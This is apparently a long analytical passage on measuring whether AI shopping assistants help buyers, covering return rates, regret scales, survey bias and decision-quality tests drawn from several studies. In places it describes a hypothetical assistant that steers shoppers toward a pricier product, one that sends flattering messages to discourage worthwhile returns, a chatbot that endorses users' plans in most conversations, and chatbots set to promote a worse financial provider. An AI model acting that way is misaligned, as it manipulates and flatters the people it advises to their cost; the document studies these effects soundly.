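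The return rate per order doesn't show how much the numbers of returned and kept orders changed. If buyers placed about as many orders each as before, a 21.7% rise in buyers and a 2.1% rise in the return rate imply roughly 24% more returned orders per person assigned. Returned orders would have risen even if the return rate had fallen by 9%. Kept orders probably rose by about a fifth too, so the extra returns aren't a sign that the chatbot did harm.

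The share of customer ratings with four or five stars was 4.5% higher with the chatbot, but only 1,008 people rated their orders, and the p-value was between 0.05 and 0.10. There were eight comparisons of returns and ratings across the experiments, so one result that weak could easily be due to chance.

The message saying that no service was available is also an undemanding baseline. Some people may have gone away annoyed, which would make the chatbot look better than it was. To deal with this, Fang and colleagues report further comparisons, including some with human agents:

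| Service tested | Compared with | Change in sales | Change in conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | no service | +16.3% | +21.7% |
| Chatbot | human agents | +3.7% (not significant) | −1.0% (not significant) |
| Chatbot, with humans taking unresolved questions | no service | +25.0% | +29.0% |
| Chatbot, with humans taking unresolved questions | human agents | +11.5% (p below 0.10) | +4.8% (not significant) |

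The chatbot sold about as much as human agents did, so most of its advantage over the automatic message probably came from answering people's questions at all. Fang and colleagues take the similar sales as a sign that the chatbot matched the quality of human service, but sales alone don't show that. They don't report returns for the comparisons with human agents, and the platform didn't let them see the conversations, so we don't know whether the chatbot's answers were accurate or whether it ever told anyone not to buy.

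Return rates may also understate dissatisfaction because, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge, people may keep products they dislike when returns are costly. Buyers in this experiment spent $27 on average, often on goods from another country, so many might keep a purchase that disappointed them.

### Where returns fell

The platform's other experiments provide stronger evidence on returns, though none involved a conversational recommender. In one, AI interpreted and translated shoppers' search queries. In another, it wrote product descriptions, which appeared above any that people had already written. In a third, it wrote marketing messages that the platform sent to customers' phones. The last column below applies the limit above to show how much of a fall in the return rate could come from new buyers who never return anything.

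| Use of AI | Change in conversion | Change in return rate | Largest fall from new buyers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-sale chatbot | +21.7% | +2.1% (not significant) | 17.8% |
| Search queries | +1.2% | −1.4% (not significant) | 1.1% |
| Product descriptions | +1.3% | −3.9% | 1.3% |
| Phone messages | +3.0% | −11.4% | 2.9% |

For product descriptions, the fall in returns is about three times what new buyers alone could produce. Fuller descriptions probably helped people choose. Nearly half of the platform's own products previously had little or no written description. In the English-language part of the experiment, where the researchers could check, sales rose only for products whose original description was under 50 words. The descriptions may also have stopped some people from buying things that wouldn't have suited them. That would also lower the return rate by changing who buys, but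 it would benefit the people who didn't buy.

The result for phone messages is harder to believe. Only about 40% of the people assigned to AI-written messages received them. If those people account for the whole effect, their return rate must have fallen by more than a quarter, which is a large effect for a notification. The true effect may well be smaller, since the margin of error runs from about 4% to 19%.

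Fang and colleagues had no return data for an experiment with Google advertisements, in which AI-written titles did not significantly change sales. For the remaining two experiments, on disputed payments and live translation for customer service agents, they had only the platform's summary results.

### An assistant beside a live salesperson

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant in Online Shopping*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that talked with shoppers. It worked alongside livestream selling, in which a presenter shows products on live video while viewers comment and buy. The University of Miami (2025) identifies the platform as Alibaba, which employed one of the researchers.

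Presenters tend to move fast and stress that stock is limited, and they can't answer thousands of viewers one by one. The assistant could chat privately with each viewer about the product, discounts or an order. It also monitored viewers' comments and offered help, with a waving icon, when it detected a request it could handle. The experiment ran for five days in February 2021, well before ChatGPT, so the technology was less capable than today's.

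More than 10 million people took part, and the platform gave the researchers a random sample of 132,199. People with the assistant placed 3.0% more orders and spent about 11% more than those without it. Their return rate was 3.5% rather than 4.0%, a relative reduction of 12.55%. The platform rescaled some of its data to keep them confidential, so the relative change may be more reliable than the two rates. The return rate is the average of each buyer's share of returned items, so someone who bought one item counts as much as someone who bought 20.

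Wang and colleagues calculated the return rate for the 35,164 people who bought something, which raises the same selection problem as in the chatbot experiment. They checked that buyers in the two groups were similar in observable ways, such as past purchases, and got almost the same result after pairing each buyer with a similar one from the other group. They also used a Heckman model, which first estimates who will buy and then adjusts for this when estimating who will return something. These checks help, but matching can't account for differences that the platform didn't record, such as how doubtful someone felt before buying.

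The small increase in orders is more reassuring because it limits how much new buyers alone could have lowered the return rate. If the number of buyers also rose by about 3%, that limit is 2.9%. The fall was probably larger, although its margin of error is wide, from roughly 3% to 22%.

Differences between products and between presenters also suggest that the assistant helped by giving people information. Returns fell significantly for new products, which had no sales records or reviews, but not for products that had already sold. They also fell significantly for presenters with many followers, who have the least time for each viewer, but not for other presenters. Viewers who opened the chat themselves returned purchases less often than people without the assistant. Wang and colleagues warn against treating this last result as causal, since people who ask questions may be more careful anyway.

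This experiment is the best evidence so far that a shopping assistant can lower returns. But its baseline was a fast-talking presenter with no assistant, and a chat window might reduce returns by less on an ordinary shop page, where people can take their time. Spending also rose 11% while orders rose 3%, so the average order cost about 8% more. The lower return rate doesn't show that the more expensive products were worth the extra money.

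### What happens when praise is too high

Sahoo, Dellarocas and Srinivasan (2018), in *The Impact of Online Product Reviews on Product Returns*, tested directly whether making a product look better than it is leads to more returns. Using two years of purchases from a North American retailer, they compared people who bought the same product when its page had different reviews. Buyers returned products less often when there were more reviews, and more that other customers had marked as helpful.

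They then looked at products whose displayed rating differed from the true average. If a site rounds to the nearest half star, for instance, a product with an average of 4.24 shows four stars and one with 4.26 shows four and a half, though customers like them about equally. Buyers returned products more often when the displayed rating was higher than the true average.

This is close to what happens to group 2 with the promoting assistant. It suggests that an assistant's exaggeration will affect the return rate, at least at shops where returns are easy. But a slightly inflated rating is a mild exaggeration. An assistant could exaggerate much more, or make only true statements about whichever product pays best.

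### Free returns, over-ordering and fraud

Shops can change their return rates without changing their advice. In a survey the National Retail Federation produced with Happy Returns, which sells return services, 72% of retailers had started charging for at least one return method in the past year. Of the retailers that described the effects of these fees, 53% reported lower return rates and 47% reported more complaints. If a shop introduced a fee in the same month as an assistant, it might wrongly credit the assistant with the fall in returns. A randomised experiment avoids this problem, as long as both groups face the same return policy.

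When returns are free, people can order things they aren't sure about, and this may be good for them. Suppose that Tom wants a jacket that costs $60. It is worth $100 to him if it fits and nothing if it doesn't. There is a 60% chance that the medium fits and a 40% chance that the large does, and returning a jacket costs him $2 of trouble. If he orders only the medium, and gives up if it doesn't fit, he gains $23.20 on average:

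0.6 × $40 − 0.4 × $2 = $23.20

If Tom orders both sizes and sends one back, he gains $38. An assistant that suggested this would make him $14.80 better off while raising his expected return rate from 40% to 50%.

Retailers call this bracketing, and the federation regards it as normal but costly. The shop pays for the extra parcels and may pass the cost on in its prices. An assistant that could tell Tom his size would make the extra parcels unnecessary. Sahoo and colleagues similarly found that when a product had few reviews, people were more likely to buy alternatives alongside it, and they returned more.

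Returning things doesn't seem to put customers off. Montaguti, Neslin and Valentini (2025), in *Free-Riding Product Returns to Drive Profits*, followed about 1,500 customers of an online fashion shop over five years. Customers who returned things tended to buy more and return more later, though Montaguti and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Customers may learn from a return what suits them, or a fair refund may make them trust the shop. Either way, a shop would be wrong to treat every return as a failure of its assistant.

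Other returns have little to do with whether the product suited the buyer. Some people buy a dress, wear it to a party and send it back, which retailers call wardrobing. Others send back an empty box or a counterfeit. Retailers in the federation's survey estimated that 9% of returns were fraudulent, not counting bracketing or wardrobing. In a randomised experiment these returns should be about equally common in both groups, unless the assistant attracts different buyers. They still add noise that makes a real effect harder to detect.

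Some shoppers keep things they don't want, and their regret won't appear in the return rate even when returns are free. When the federation asked shoppers to pick a "returns personality", the choices included someone who keeps the product and complains later, someone who means to send it back but never does, and someone who never returns anything.

### Purchases that can't go back

Many things an assistant might recommend can't be returned, such as a restaurant meal, a haircut or a concert. A Ctrip customer who spends a night in a noisy hotel can complain and may get some money back, but can't return the stay.

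Cancellations are a poor substitute for returns because people usually cancel a hotel booking before they have seen the room. They may have changed their plans or found a lower price, neither of which shows whether the hotel would have suited them. Investors can sell a fund they regret buying, but they get the current market price instead of a refund, and it may take years to find out whether the fund was a bad choice. An evaluator usually has to ask people who took advice about purchases like these whether it helped.

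## Reported satisfaction and regret

People asked only "How satisfied are you?" may rate the conversation, the product or the decision, and their answers don't show which. A shopper can enjoy a quick, friendly chat and end up with headphones that hurt, or love the headphones but have paid too much for them. If the assistant talks a shopper out of buying, they have no product to rate, but they may have made a good decision.

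### Questionnaires about the conversation

According to the review *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (2022), most of what researchers know about users' opinions of conversational recommenders comes from questionnaires that people fill in during a study, for example after a set task. In one such questionnaire, *CRS-Que* (2024), people say how far they agree with statements covering 18 qualities, from accuracy to rapport. The short version in *Navigating User Experience of ChatGPT-based Conversational Recommender Systems* (2024) includes "The chatbot gave me good suggestions", "The chatbot cared about me" and "I will use this chatbot frequently".

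CRS-Que was validated on two systems, one for exploring music and one for buying a phone. To validate its forerunner, Jin, Chen and colleagues (*Key Qualities of Conversational Recommender Systems*) had 265 people try a music chatbot for two minutes, use it to find five favourite songs, and then rate 37 statements. The researchers dropped anyone who took far too long or failed the attention checks, which left 173. They then checked whether statements about the same quality drew similar answers, using Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the answers become more strongly correlated. It ranged from 0.78 to 0.93, which is good. They couldn't check overall satisfaction this way because it had only one statement.

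In a study by Jin and colleagues, people who found the chatbot useful tended to be more satisfied, and satisfied people were more likely to say they would use it again. But they answered every question in one sitting, so a good mood could have raised all their answers. The researchers didn't ask whether people were still playing the songs it recommended a month later.

CRS-Que has no statement about whether the person needed the product, whether the price was fair, or whether something else would have been better. It does include a statement about intending to buy, and agreement counts as a good sign. The promoting assistant in the headphones example could score very well on that statement, while an assistant that rightly advised against a purchase would score badly.

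Some evaluators save money by giving transcripts to outsiders and asking them to guess how the user felt. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, tested this with 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. About five people rated each conversation on all 18 qualities. For satisfaction, the reliability of a single rating was 0.30, on a scale where 1 would mean that ratings reflected only differences between conversations. Averaging several raters helps:

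reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the reliability of a single rater. Using five raters raises reliability from 0.30 to about 0.68, and using ten would raise it to 0.81. Single ratings of how human the recommender seemed were much less reliable, at 0.12.

The study didn't collect the user's own opinion, so even ten raters who agreed could all be wrong about the user. The raters also barely distinguished satisfaction from trust, intention to use the system and intention to buy. Müller and colleagues call this a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences every answer. High scores on all four measures may therefore reflect only that impression.

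### Well-rated advice that changed little

People can also think highly of advice that doesn't visibly change what they do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to divide a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. The lottery was real, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, some people discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. About a quarter of the 572 participants served as advisers.

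People with an AI adviser rated the advice much more highly than people with a human one (d = 0.89, where d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers). If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person with an AI adviser gave a higher rating than about 81% of those with a human one. They also found the AI more trustworthy (d = 0.92) and more convincing (d = 0.91).

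Their donations didn't follow the same pattern. People gave £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The advice may still have had an effect, because the evidence against a difference between AI advice and no advice was weak, and a real gap of several pounds would fit the data. Some people may also have raised their donations while others lowered them, although the amount people named before the chat strongly predicted what they gave.

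The transcripts suggest why the AI was rated so highly. It wrote 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and was much more likely to give reasons. It also endorsed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans. But when advisers named an amount, their suggestions were similar, averaging £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans. With both kinds of adviser, people who felt that the adviser agreed with them tended to rate the advice a little higher and to see the adviser as less manipulative.

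The human advisers were other participants with no special expertise, so they were a weak comparison for the AI. There is no single correct donation, so people may have understood their choice better without changing it, but they weren't significantly more confident in their decisions. If advice doesn't change a choice, any benefit has to come from something else, such as saved time or peace of mind, and a high rating for the adviser doesn't show that people got either.

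### Regret over the outcome and over the choosing

Questions about regret concern the decision rather than the adviser. There are two kinds of regret, and a buyer can feel either without the other. Outcome regret is wishing you had chosen something else, while process regret is wishing you had chosen in a different way, perhaps by reading more reviews or spending less time on them.

The Decision Regret Scale, which Brehaut and colleagues published in 2003, asks patients to look back on a medical decision. They respond to five statements by choosing one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Each answer scores 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, with higher scores for more regret, and the result is the average. Suppose a member of group 1, who paid $90 for the promoted headphones (P), answers once before hearing of the equally good $60 pair (F) and again just after a friend tells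 them about it.

| Statement | Before hearing about F | After hearing about F |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | strongly agree, 0 | disagree, 75 |
| I regret the choice that was made | strongly disagree, 0 | agree, 75 |
| I would make the same choice again | agree, 25 | strongly disagree, 100 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | strongly disagree, 0 | disagree, 25 |
| The decision was a wise one | agree, 25 | disagree, 75 |
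| Average | 10 | 70 |

The statement about harm fits a decision about surgery better than a choice of headphones, and it may keep scores low for people who made ordinary purchases. The single score also combines the two kinds of regret.

Lee and Cotte's 2009 post-purchase regret scale, designed for shopping, measures regret about the outcome separately from regret about the process. It has 16 statements in four sets, each averaged separately. Two sets cover regret about the outcome, either because another product would have been better or because the purchase mattered less than expected. The other two cover regret about putting too little or too much thought into the decision. After hearing about F, our buyer might score high on the sets for better alternatives and too little thought. Someone who spent an hour chatting and then bought the pair they had wanted all along might regret only the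 wasted effort.

Neither scale includes an item about the assistant. People who relied on an assistant may blame it rather than themselves, so an evaluator could add a statement such as "I wish I had not relied on the assistant's advice".

The best time to ask depends on what people are rating. They can judge the conversation as soon as it ends. Questions about how they chose should come soon after they decide, before they know how things turned out. In a series of experiments, Baron and Hershey (1988) found that people judged the same decision more harshly when it had a bad outcome, even though the decision-maker couldn't have foreseen it. Questions about the product have to wait until people have used it, which might take a few weeks for headphones and years for a pension. The return window also matters, because a question about regret may remind someone to send the product back while the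 shop still accepts returns.

The timing of a survey matters even more when an assistant has talked someone out of a purchase. Gilovich and Medvec found in the 1990s that people tend to regret their actions more in the short run and their inaction more in the long run. A survey a week later might therefore make an assistant that discourages buying look more helpful than it was.

### Regret needs a known alternative

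The buyer's score rose from 10 to 70 although the headphones hadn't changed. In regret theory, which the economists Loomes and Sugden proposed in 1982, how people feel about an outcome depends partly on what they would have had if they had chosen differently. A simple version for shoppers is:

reason for regret = gain from the best option they know of − gain from the option they chose

Until group 1 hears about F, the only alternative they know is buying nothing, which would have gained them $0. They gained $10 from P, so they are pleased. Group 2 lost $10, so they wish they had bought nothing.

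| | Gain from P | Reason for regret before hearing about F | Reason for regret after hearing about F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (40 people) | +$10 | none | $30 |
| Group 2 (30 people) | −$10 | $10 | $30 |

A survey of all 70 buyers, taken before they hear about F, would find that 43% regret their purchase. With the plain assistant, nobody would have reason for regret. Regret can therefore distinguish the two assistants where conversion can't, even if returns are too much trouble for anyone to make. But the survey would miss the $30 that each member of group 1 lost by not hearing about F.

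Measuring regret would also miss the plain assistant's benefit. The plain assistant leaves shoppers $6 better off on average, but regret is zero with or without it. With no assistant, the members of group 2 buy nothing and don't regret missing a $20 gain because they don't know about it. A survey sent only to buyers wouldn't reach them anyway.

One remedy is to show people the alternatives before asking, much as Salvi and colleagues told their ebook readers which titles were sponsored. Researchers should do this while people can still return the product. If it's too late to swap P for F, learning about F only gives group 1 a reason to be unhappy.

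### Good decisions that people regret

Regret also depends on luck. Suppose an assistant is advising laptop buyers on whether to pay $60 for a warranty. Each buyer has a 5% chance of needing a repair, which would cost $400 without the warranty.

| Decision | Laptop survives (95%) | Laptop breaks (5%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the warranty | $0 | $400 | $20 |
| Buy the warranty | $60 | $60 | $60 |

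People can be happier with bad advice than with good advice. Suppose an assistant tells Priya not to buy a laptop warranty. This is good advice, because she can easily afford a repair and skipping the warranty saves her $40 on average. Her laptop breaks, she pays $400, and she is furious. Another assistant, which earns commission on warranties, talks Leo into buying one, although he could afford a repair too. His laptop also breaks, and he is delighted to have the warranty.

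Averaging over many customers evens out luck in what they spend, but may not do so for regret. If 100 people refuse the warranty, they pay about $2,000 in repairs, compared with $6,000 if they all buy it. About five of those who refuse will have a painful bill to regret, while the 95 who buy a warranty they never use may tell a survey that they enjoyed the peace of mind. The warranty will have been worth buying for some of them, such as those who couldn't find $400 in an emergency. For everyone else, the assistant whose advice costs more could score better on a regret survey.

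### Reassurance after the sale

An assistant can also reduce regret directly. Suppose the promoting assistant messages each buyer a week after delivery, praising their taste and mentioning how many other people love P. Some members of group 2, who had begun to feel they had overpaid, decide the headphones are fine. Their satisfaction goes up and their regret goes down, although the headphones are still worth $80 to them.

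If the messages relieve needless worry, that is a real benefit. But doubt can also lead people to make a worthwhile return. If the trouble of returning P is equivalent to losing $5, people in group 2 would be better off returning it than keeping it and losing $10. If reassurance persuades all 30 of them to keep it, they lose $150 more in total than if they had returned it, while the shop sees fewer returns and better survey results. Return rates and survey results, which might have been used to check each other, would then be wrong in the same direction.

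An assistant can have this effect without trying to hide a bad purchase, since the encouragement in Maier and colleagues' transcripts came without any sales incentive. A shop could measure the effect by sending the messages to a random half of buyers. Having someone other than the assistant ask the questions would also help, since people may not want to complain to the adviser that has just congratulated them.

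### What happened to regret when decisions improved

Medicine provides a useful test of whether regret falls when people make better decisions. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that sets out the options for a treatment or screening test, explains what is likely to happen with each, and helps patients work out what matters to them. It does much the same job as an assistant with nothing to sell. A review updated in 2024 by Stacey and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, covered 209 studies of these aids.

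Compared with usual care, the aids raised patients' knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100. Patients were also about 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. But the groups' scores on the Decision Regret Scale differed by only about one point out of 100, which wasn't statistically significant.

Regret may not have changed because the better choices didn't matter much to patients. There may also have been little regret to remove, since many people make peace with a medical decision. Or the decision aid may have given people more to regret when things went badly, because it told them about the options they turned down. The last two explanations seem to me at least as likely as the first, and they also apply to shopping assistants, so finding no change in regret doesn't show that an assistant didn't help.

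### Consumer surveys

*Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reports a survey by SmartCustomer which found that some people regret following AI's advice on what to buy. SmartCustomer, a review site formerly called Sitejabber, offers an app that brings its customer reviews into ChatGPT, so it stands to gain if shoppers conclude that AI needs better sources.

Some regret is to be expected, because anyone who buys enough things will probably regret one of them, with or without AI. As with the survey of returns, a comparison group would be needed to show that the AI's advice caused the regret.

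Surveys can also seem to contradict each other because their questions differ. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 846 US consumers in late 2025. Among those who had used AI while shopping for a recent purchase, 62% said its information had ended up wasting their time, and 54% said they had to double-check everything. Yet in a survey of 1,000 consumers for Akeneo, which sells software for managing product information, 84% of people who had bought something on an AI's recommendation reported a positive experience (E-Commerce Times, *Despite Satisfying Advice, Consumer AI Distrust Persists*).

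Both figures could be true, because Gartner asked about the information and Akeneo asked about the experience of people who went on to buy. Someone who found the advice useless and ignored it could count in Gartner's figure but not in Akeneo's. Someone could also waste half an hour on bad answers, get one good one, and be happy with the product.

### Who answers and what they remember

Most customers ignore surveys, and those who reply may not be typical. In the customer service experiment by Fang and colleagues, about a third of buyers rated their orders. The headphones example shows how much this can matter. Of the 70 people who bought P, 30 (43%) regret it.

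| Who replies | Contented replies | Regretful replies | Share reporting regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40 | 30 | 43% |
| Half of the contented, a fifth of the regretful | 20 | 6 | 23% |
| A quarter of the contented, half of the regretful | 10 | 15 | 60% |

A shop that got the 26 replies in the second row couldn't tell how far off its 23% was. If none of the 44 people who didn't reply had regrets, the true figure would be 9% (6 of 70). If all 44 did, it would be 71% (50 of 70). Surveying more customers wouldn't narrow this range unless a larger share of them replied. It would be better to survey a small random sample and follow up with reminders and payment.

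Randomly assigning people to an assistant doesn't prevent nonresponse bias in a satisfaction survey, because the assistant can affect who replies. For instance, people who had a friendly chat may be more willing to answer the shop's survey. An evaluator should therefore report the response rate for each group.

People who do reply may misremember. Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000) found that people recalling a past choice tended to attribute more of the good features to the option they had picked and more of the bad to the one they had rejected. A buyer of P might remember always wanting comfort, when they had actually asked for something cheap. The buyer may also forget whether an idea came from the assistant, a friend or an advertisement.

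A conversational recommender has an advantage here over a shop page because people often tell it what they want. If someone asked for headphones under $70 that stay comfortable for an hour, an evaluator can show them that request a month later and ask whether the headphones meet it. That question is harder to answer from a vague sense of contentment, and the part about price doesn't depend on memory.

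## Decision quality

Decision quality is how close a person's choice came to the best available option, judged by their own needs and priorities. An evaluator can often assess it from the person's request and the shop's catalogue, without a survey. What people report about a purchase depends on their mood, their luck and the alternatives they know about.

### Four tests of a choice

An evaluator can apply four tests, which become more demanding down the list:

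- Requirements: the option has everything the person said it must have.
- Dominance: no other available option is at least as good on every attribute and better on one.
- Cost: where someone can calculate what each option would cost the person, no option that does the same job costs less.
- Loss: the option is worth almost as much to the person as the best one would have been.

The loss test uses the person's own weights, meaning how much each attribute matters to them compared with the others. For person i:

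L_i = value of the best option − value of the chosen option

Both values are net of price. Suppose the shoppers in the headphones example insist only on a wireless pair, and F and P are both wireless and differ only in price ($60 and $90).

| Choice | Requirements | Dominance | Cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 or 2 buys F | pass | pass | pass | $0 |
| Group 1 or 2 buys P | pass | fail | fail | $30 |
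| Group 2 buys nothing | doesn't apply | pass | doesn't apply | $20 |

Without an assistant, group 2 mistakenly buys nothing. Only the loss test detects this mistake, because buying nothing costs less than F and so passes the dominance test. The loss test can also detect a bad purchase that the dominance test misses. If P had deeper bass and F were more comfortable, neither would dominate the other, but anyone who valued the two pairs equally would lose $30 by buying P.

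Over all 100 shoppers, the average loss is $0 with the plain assistant, $6 with no assistant and $21 with the promoting one. Subtracting one average from another gives the benefit of the advice:

benefit = average loss under the baseline − average loss with the advice

The value of the best option appears in both losses, so subtracting one loss from the other cancels it. Compared with no assistant, the promoting assistant's benefit is $6 − $21, or −$15, as before. The subtraction works only if shoppers have the same options and weights in both situations.

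### Checking firm requirements

The requirements test takes reliable facts about every product. Hallak and colleagues applied it to car recommendations from seven language models. They used 149 requests from Reddit users who had specified a drivetrain, such as four-wheel drive, or a type of transmission. Each model answered each request three times, for a total of 3,129 answers.

Of the recommended cars, 356 were confirmed to meet the requirement and 34 to break it. The other 2,739 answers, or 88%, went into a category for cases that couldn't be resolved or had to be classified separately. For instance, a car model may come with several transmissions, and the answer may not specify the version.

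The models broke a requirement in at least 1% of all answers and in 9% of those with a clear verdict, though answers with a clear verdict may not be typical. Mistral-14B, a small model, made half of the confirmed errors. GPT-5 and Claude Opus had no confirmed errors, but Hallak and colleagues could confirm only 80 and 44 of their 447 answers, respectively, as correct. The check also did not cover price or anything else the person had asked for.

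How much an evaluator can verify depends heavily on the product. Headphones were easier to check. Of 924 answers to people who needed a particular type of connection, the researchers confirmed 795 as suitable, found no errors, and could not verify the other 129.

A model can disagree with other people's recommendations and still be right, so using those recommendations as the answer key is an unreliable shortcut. Hallak and colleagues found that, across cars, laptops and headphones, between 15% and 27% of the models' picks matched a product Reddit users had named in reply to the same request. They also showed six models their own car recommendation beside one from Reddit, without saying which was which. The models consistently preferred Reddit's car in only 2% to 6.5% of cases. That might mean that their first picks were good, or only that a model tends to like the same cars each time.

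### Options that are worse in every respect

Unlike the loss test, the dominance test doesn't require the evaluator to know anyone's weights. If one tent is lighter, cheaper and more waterproof than another, it is the better choice for anybody who cares about those things.

The usual laboratory method goes back to *Consumer Decision Making in Online Shopping Environments* (Häubl and Trifts, 2000). The researchers built a simulated online shop and counted how many people bought a dominated product, meaning one that was worse than another product on at least one attribute and better on none. Some shoppers had a recommendation tool that asked how much each attribute mattered to them and what minimum they would accept, then listed the products that fitted best. These shoppers searched less and made better choices. The researchers also let people swap their chosen product for another, reasoning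 that someone who wants to swap probably didn't choose well.

The dominance test is harder to apply to a real catalogue. A tent that is worse than another on every listed attribute may be the only one in a colour the buyer likes, and the test would wrongly count choosing it as a mistake. Financial products avoid much of this problem because few people choose them on taste.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used this fact to test advice from a chatbot. Each participant decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, and then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units and 3%. If someone invests x units each period, the final value is:

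(x − purchase fee) × (1 − percentage fee) × growth of the index

Both funds grow at the same rate, so only the first two terms matter.

| Invested each period | Provider A | Provider B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 × 0.91 = 43.68 | 44 × 0.97 = 42.68 | A |
| 100 | 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 | B |

One provider is better whatever the market does, so even a very cautious investor has no reason to pick the other. With no advice, 63.7% of people chose correctly. The share was 87.2% when the researchers had the chatbot promote the better provider, and 34.4% when they had it promote the worse one.

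These effects on the share of people who made a mistake are large, but the dominance test doesn't measure how much a mistake costs. In both rows of the table, choosing the wrong provider reduces the final value by a little over 2%. Annual fees could cost people much more over the decades they save for a pension.

### The Medicare drug-plan trial

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme, mainly for people over 65. Members can choose a private plan to cover their prescription drugs. This choice suits the cost test because a computer can add each plan's premium to what the plan would charge for the drugs a person already takes.

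Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, describe a randomised trial among patients of a large medical group in California, who had 22 plans to choose from for 2017. The researchers invited 29,451 people, and 1,185 joined. They assigned them to three groups:

- 384 people got a reminder to review their plan and links to public resources, including Medicare's own plan finder.
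- 391 people could use an online tool that imported their drug list from their medical records. It showed each plan's estimated total cost for them and its official quality rating, out of five stars.
- 410 people could use the same tool with a score out of 100 for each plan. It marked the three plans with the highest scores as recommended.

Both versions of the tool listed the plans in the same order, best score first, so the order can't explain any difference between the versions. The score combined each plan's cost and star rating, which were already on the screen, so it gave people no new facts.

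In the trial, 928 people completed the final survey, according to its entry in the public AEA RCT Registry, *Evaluating a Patient-Centered Tool to Help Medicare Beneficiaries Choose Prescription Drug Plans* (2019). The table compares everyone who could use the tool with scores, whether or not they opened it, to everyone who had no tool.

| Outcome | No tool | Change with information and scores |
|---|---|---|
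| Switched plan | 28% | +8 percentage points |
| Very satisfied with the process of choosing | 39% | +8 points |
| Spent more than an hour choosing | 75% | +8 points |
| Average reduction in expected cost from changing plan | $112 | +$94 |
| Chose one of the three top-scoring plans | 39% | +5 to 6 points (not significant) |

The tool without scores had smaller effects on switching, satisfaction and cost, none of them statistically significant. Neither version clearly changed how conflicted people felt about their decision.

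The cost figure is more informative than whether people switched, because someone who already has the best plan should keep it. The extra $94 saved is an average over the whole group, including people who kept their plans. Those who switched after using the scores moved to plans they could expect to cost $595 less than their old ones. People spent longer choosing, but if their time is valued at $12 an hour, it would take nearly eight extra hours to cancel out the $94. They were also more satisfied, so the extra time doesn't seem to have annoyed them.

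The cheapest plan may not be the best one. The cost estimates covered only the drugs people were already taking and any others they added. Someone who expected to fall ill might sensibly pay more for a plan that covered more, but this would count as a mistake under the cost test. The test also leaves out customer service and the convenience of the pharmacy.

### Who declined the help

Only 4% of the people invited to the trial joined it. They were younger, richer and more likely to be white than those who declined, and they used their online medical records more. Even without a tool, 28% of them switched plans, compared with about 10% of Medicare members nationally.

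Bundorf and colleagues examined whether the people who declined would have gained more than those who joined. They used machine learning to find which kinds of people the tool affected most, then predicted its effect on everyone invited. The predicted effects were largest for older people, women, people who weren't white and people who rarely or never looked at their medical records online. The tool would have increased the likelihood of switching by 3 to 4 percentage points more among those who declined than among those who joined. With the version without scores, those who declined would also have saved nearly 50% more than those who joined.

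The trial was too small to establish this firmly, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the tool had the same effect on everyone. The predictions also depend on the assumption that people who declined to take part would have responded like similar people who joined.

There is stronger evidence of another kind of selection, in who chooses to use a tool. About a fifth of the people who had access to one never opened it. Among those offered the version with scores, people who used it were 27 percentage points more likely to switch plans than people who didn't. The randomised comparison shows that using the tool caused only 10 of those points. The other 17 arose because the people who opened it were more inclined to shop around anyway. A company that compared its assistant's users with its other customers would make the assistant's effect look almost three times as large as it was.

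### When advice changes the weights

The scores contained no new facts, yet people who saw them switched plans more often than people who saw only the costs and stars, a difference significant only at the 10% level. To explain it, Bundorf and colleagues distinguish between two effects of advice. Learning is finding out what a plan costs or how many stars it has, and interpretation is changing one's mind about how much a cost or a star should matter.

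In their notation, a plan's value to a person is U(φ; β), where φ is the plan's features and β is the weight the person gives each one. The tool without scores could change only what people believed about φ. The scores also gave them a view about β. If people who saw scores behaved as though they weighted features differently from people who didn't, the scores must also have affected how people interpreted the features.

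The researchers used people's choices of plan to estimate how much weight they gave each feature. An extra star was worth $740 to people who saw only the information, and at least $257 less to people who also saw the scores. Well-known insurance brands generally counted for less in the second group too. The scores seem to have made people care more about cost. But some people may simply have trusted the label and taken a recommended plan without changing their view of what a star is worth, and their choices would look much the same in the data.

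If advice changes people's weights, the loss test no longer has a fixed standard. Suppose plan Y has one more star than plan X and costs $600 more. Advice that lowers the value someone places on a star from $740 to $400 would then change the better plan for them from Y to X.

| Weights used to judge | Better plan | Loss from choosing X | Loss from choosing Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice (a star is worth $740) | Y | $140 | $0 |
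| After the advice (a star is worth $400) | X | $0 | $200 |

If someone takes the advice and chooses X, their decision is perfect when judged by their new weights but a $140 mistake when judged by their old ones. Dana's choice of running shoes involved the same conflict.

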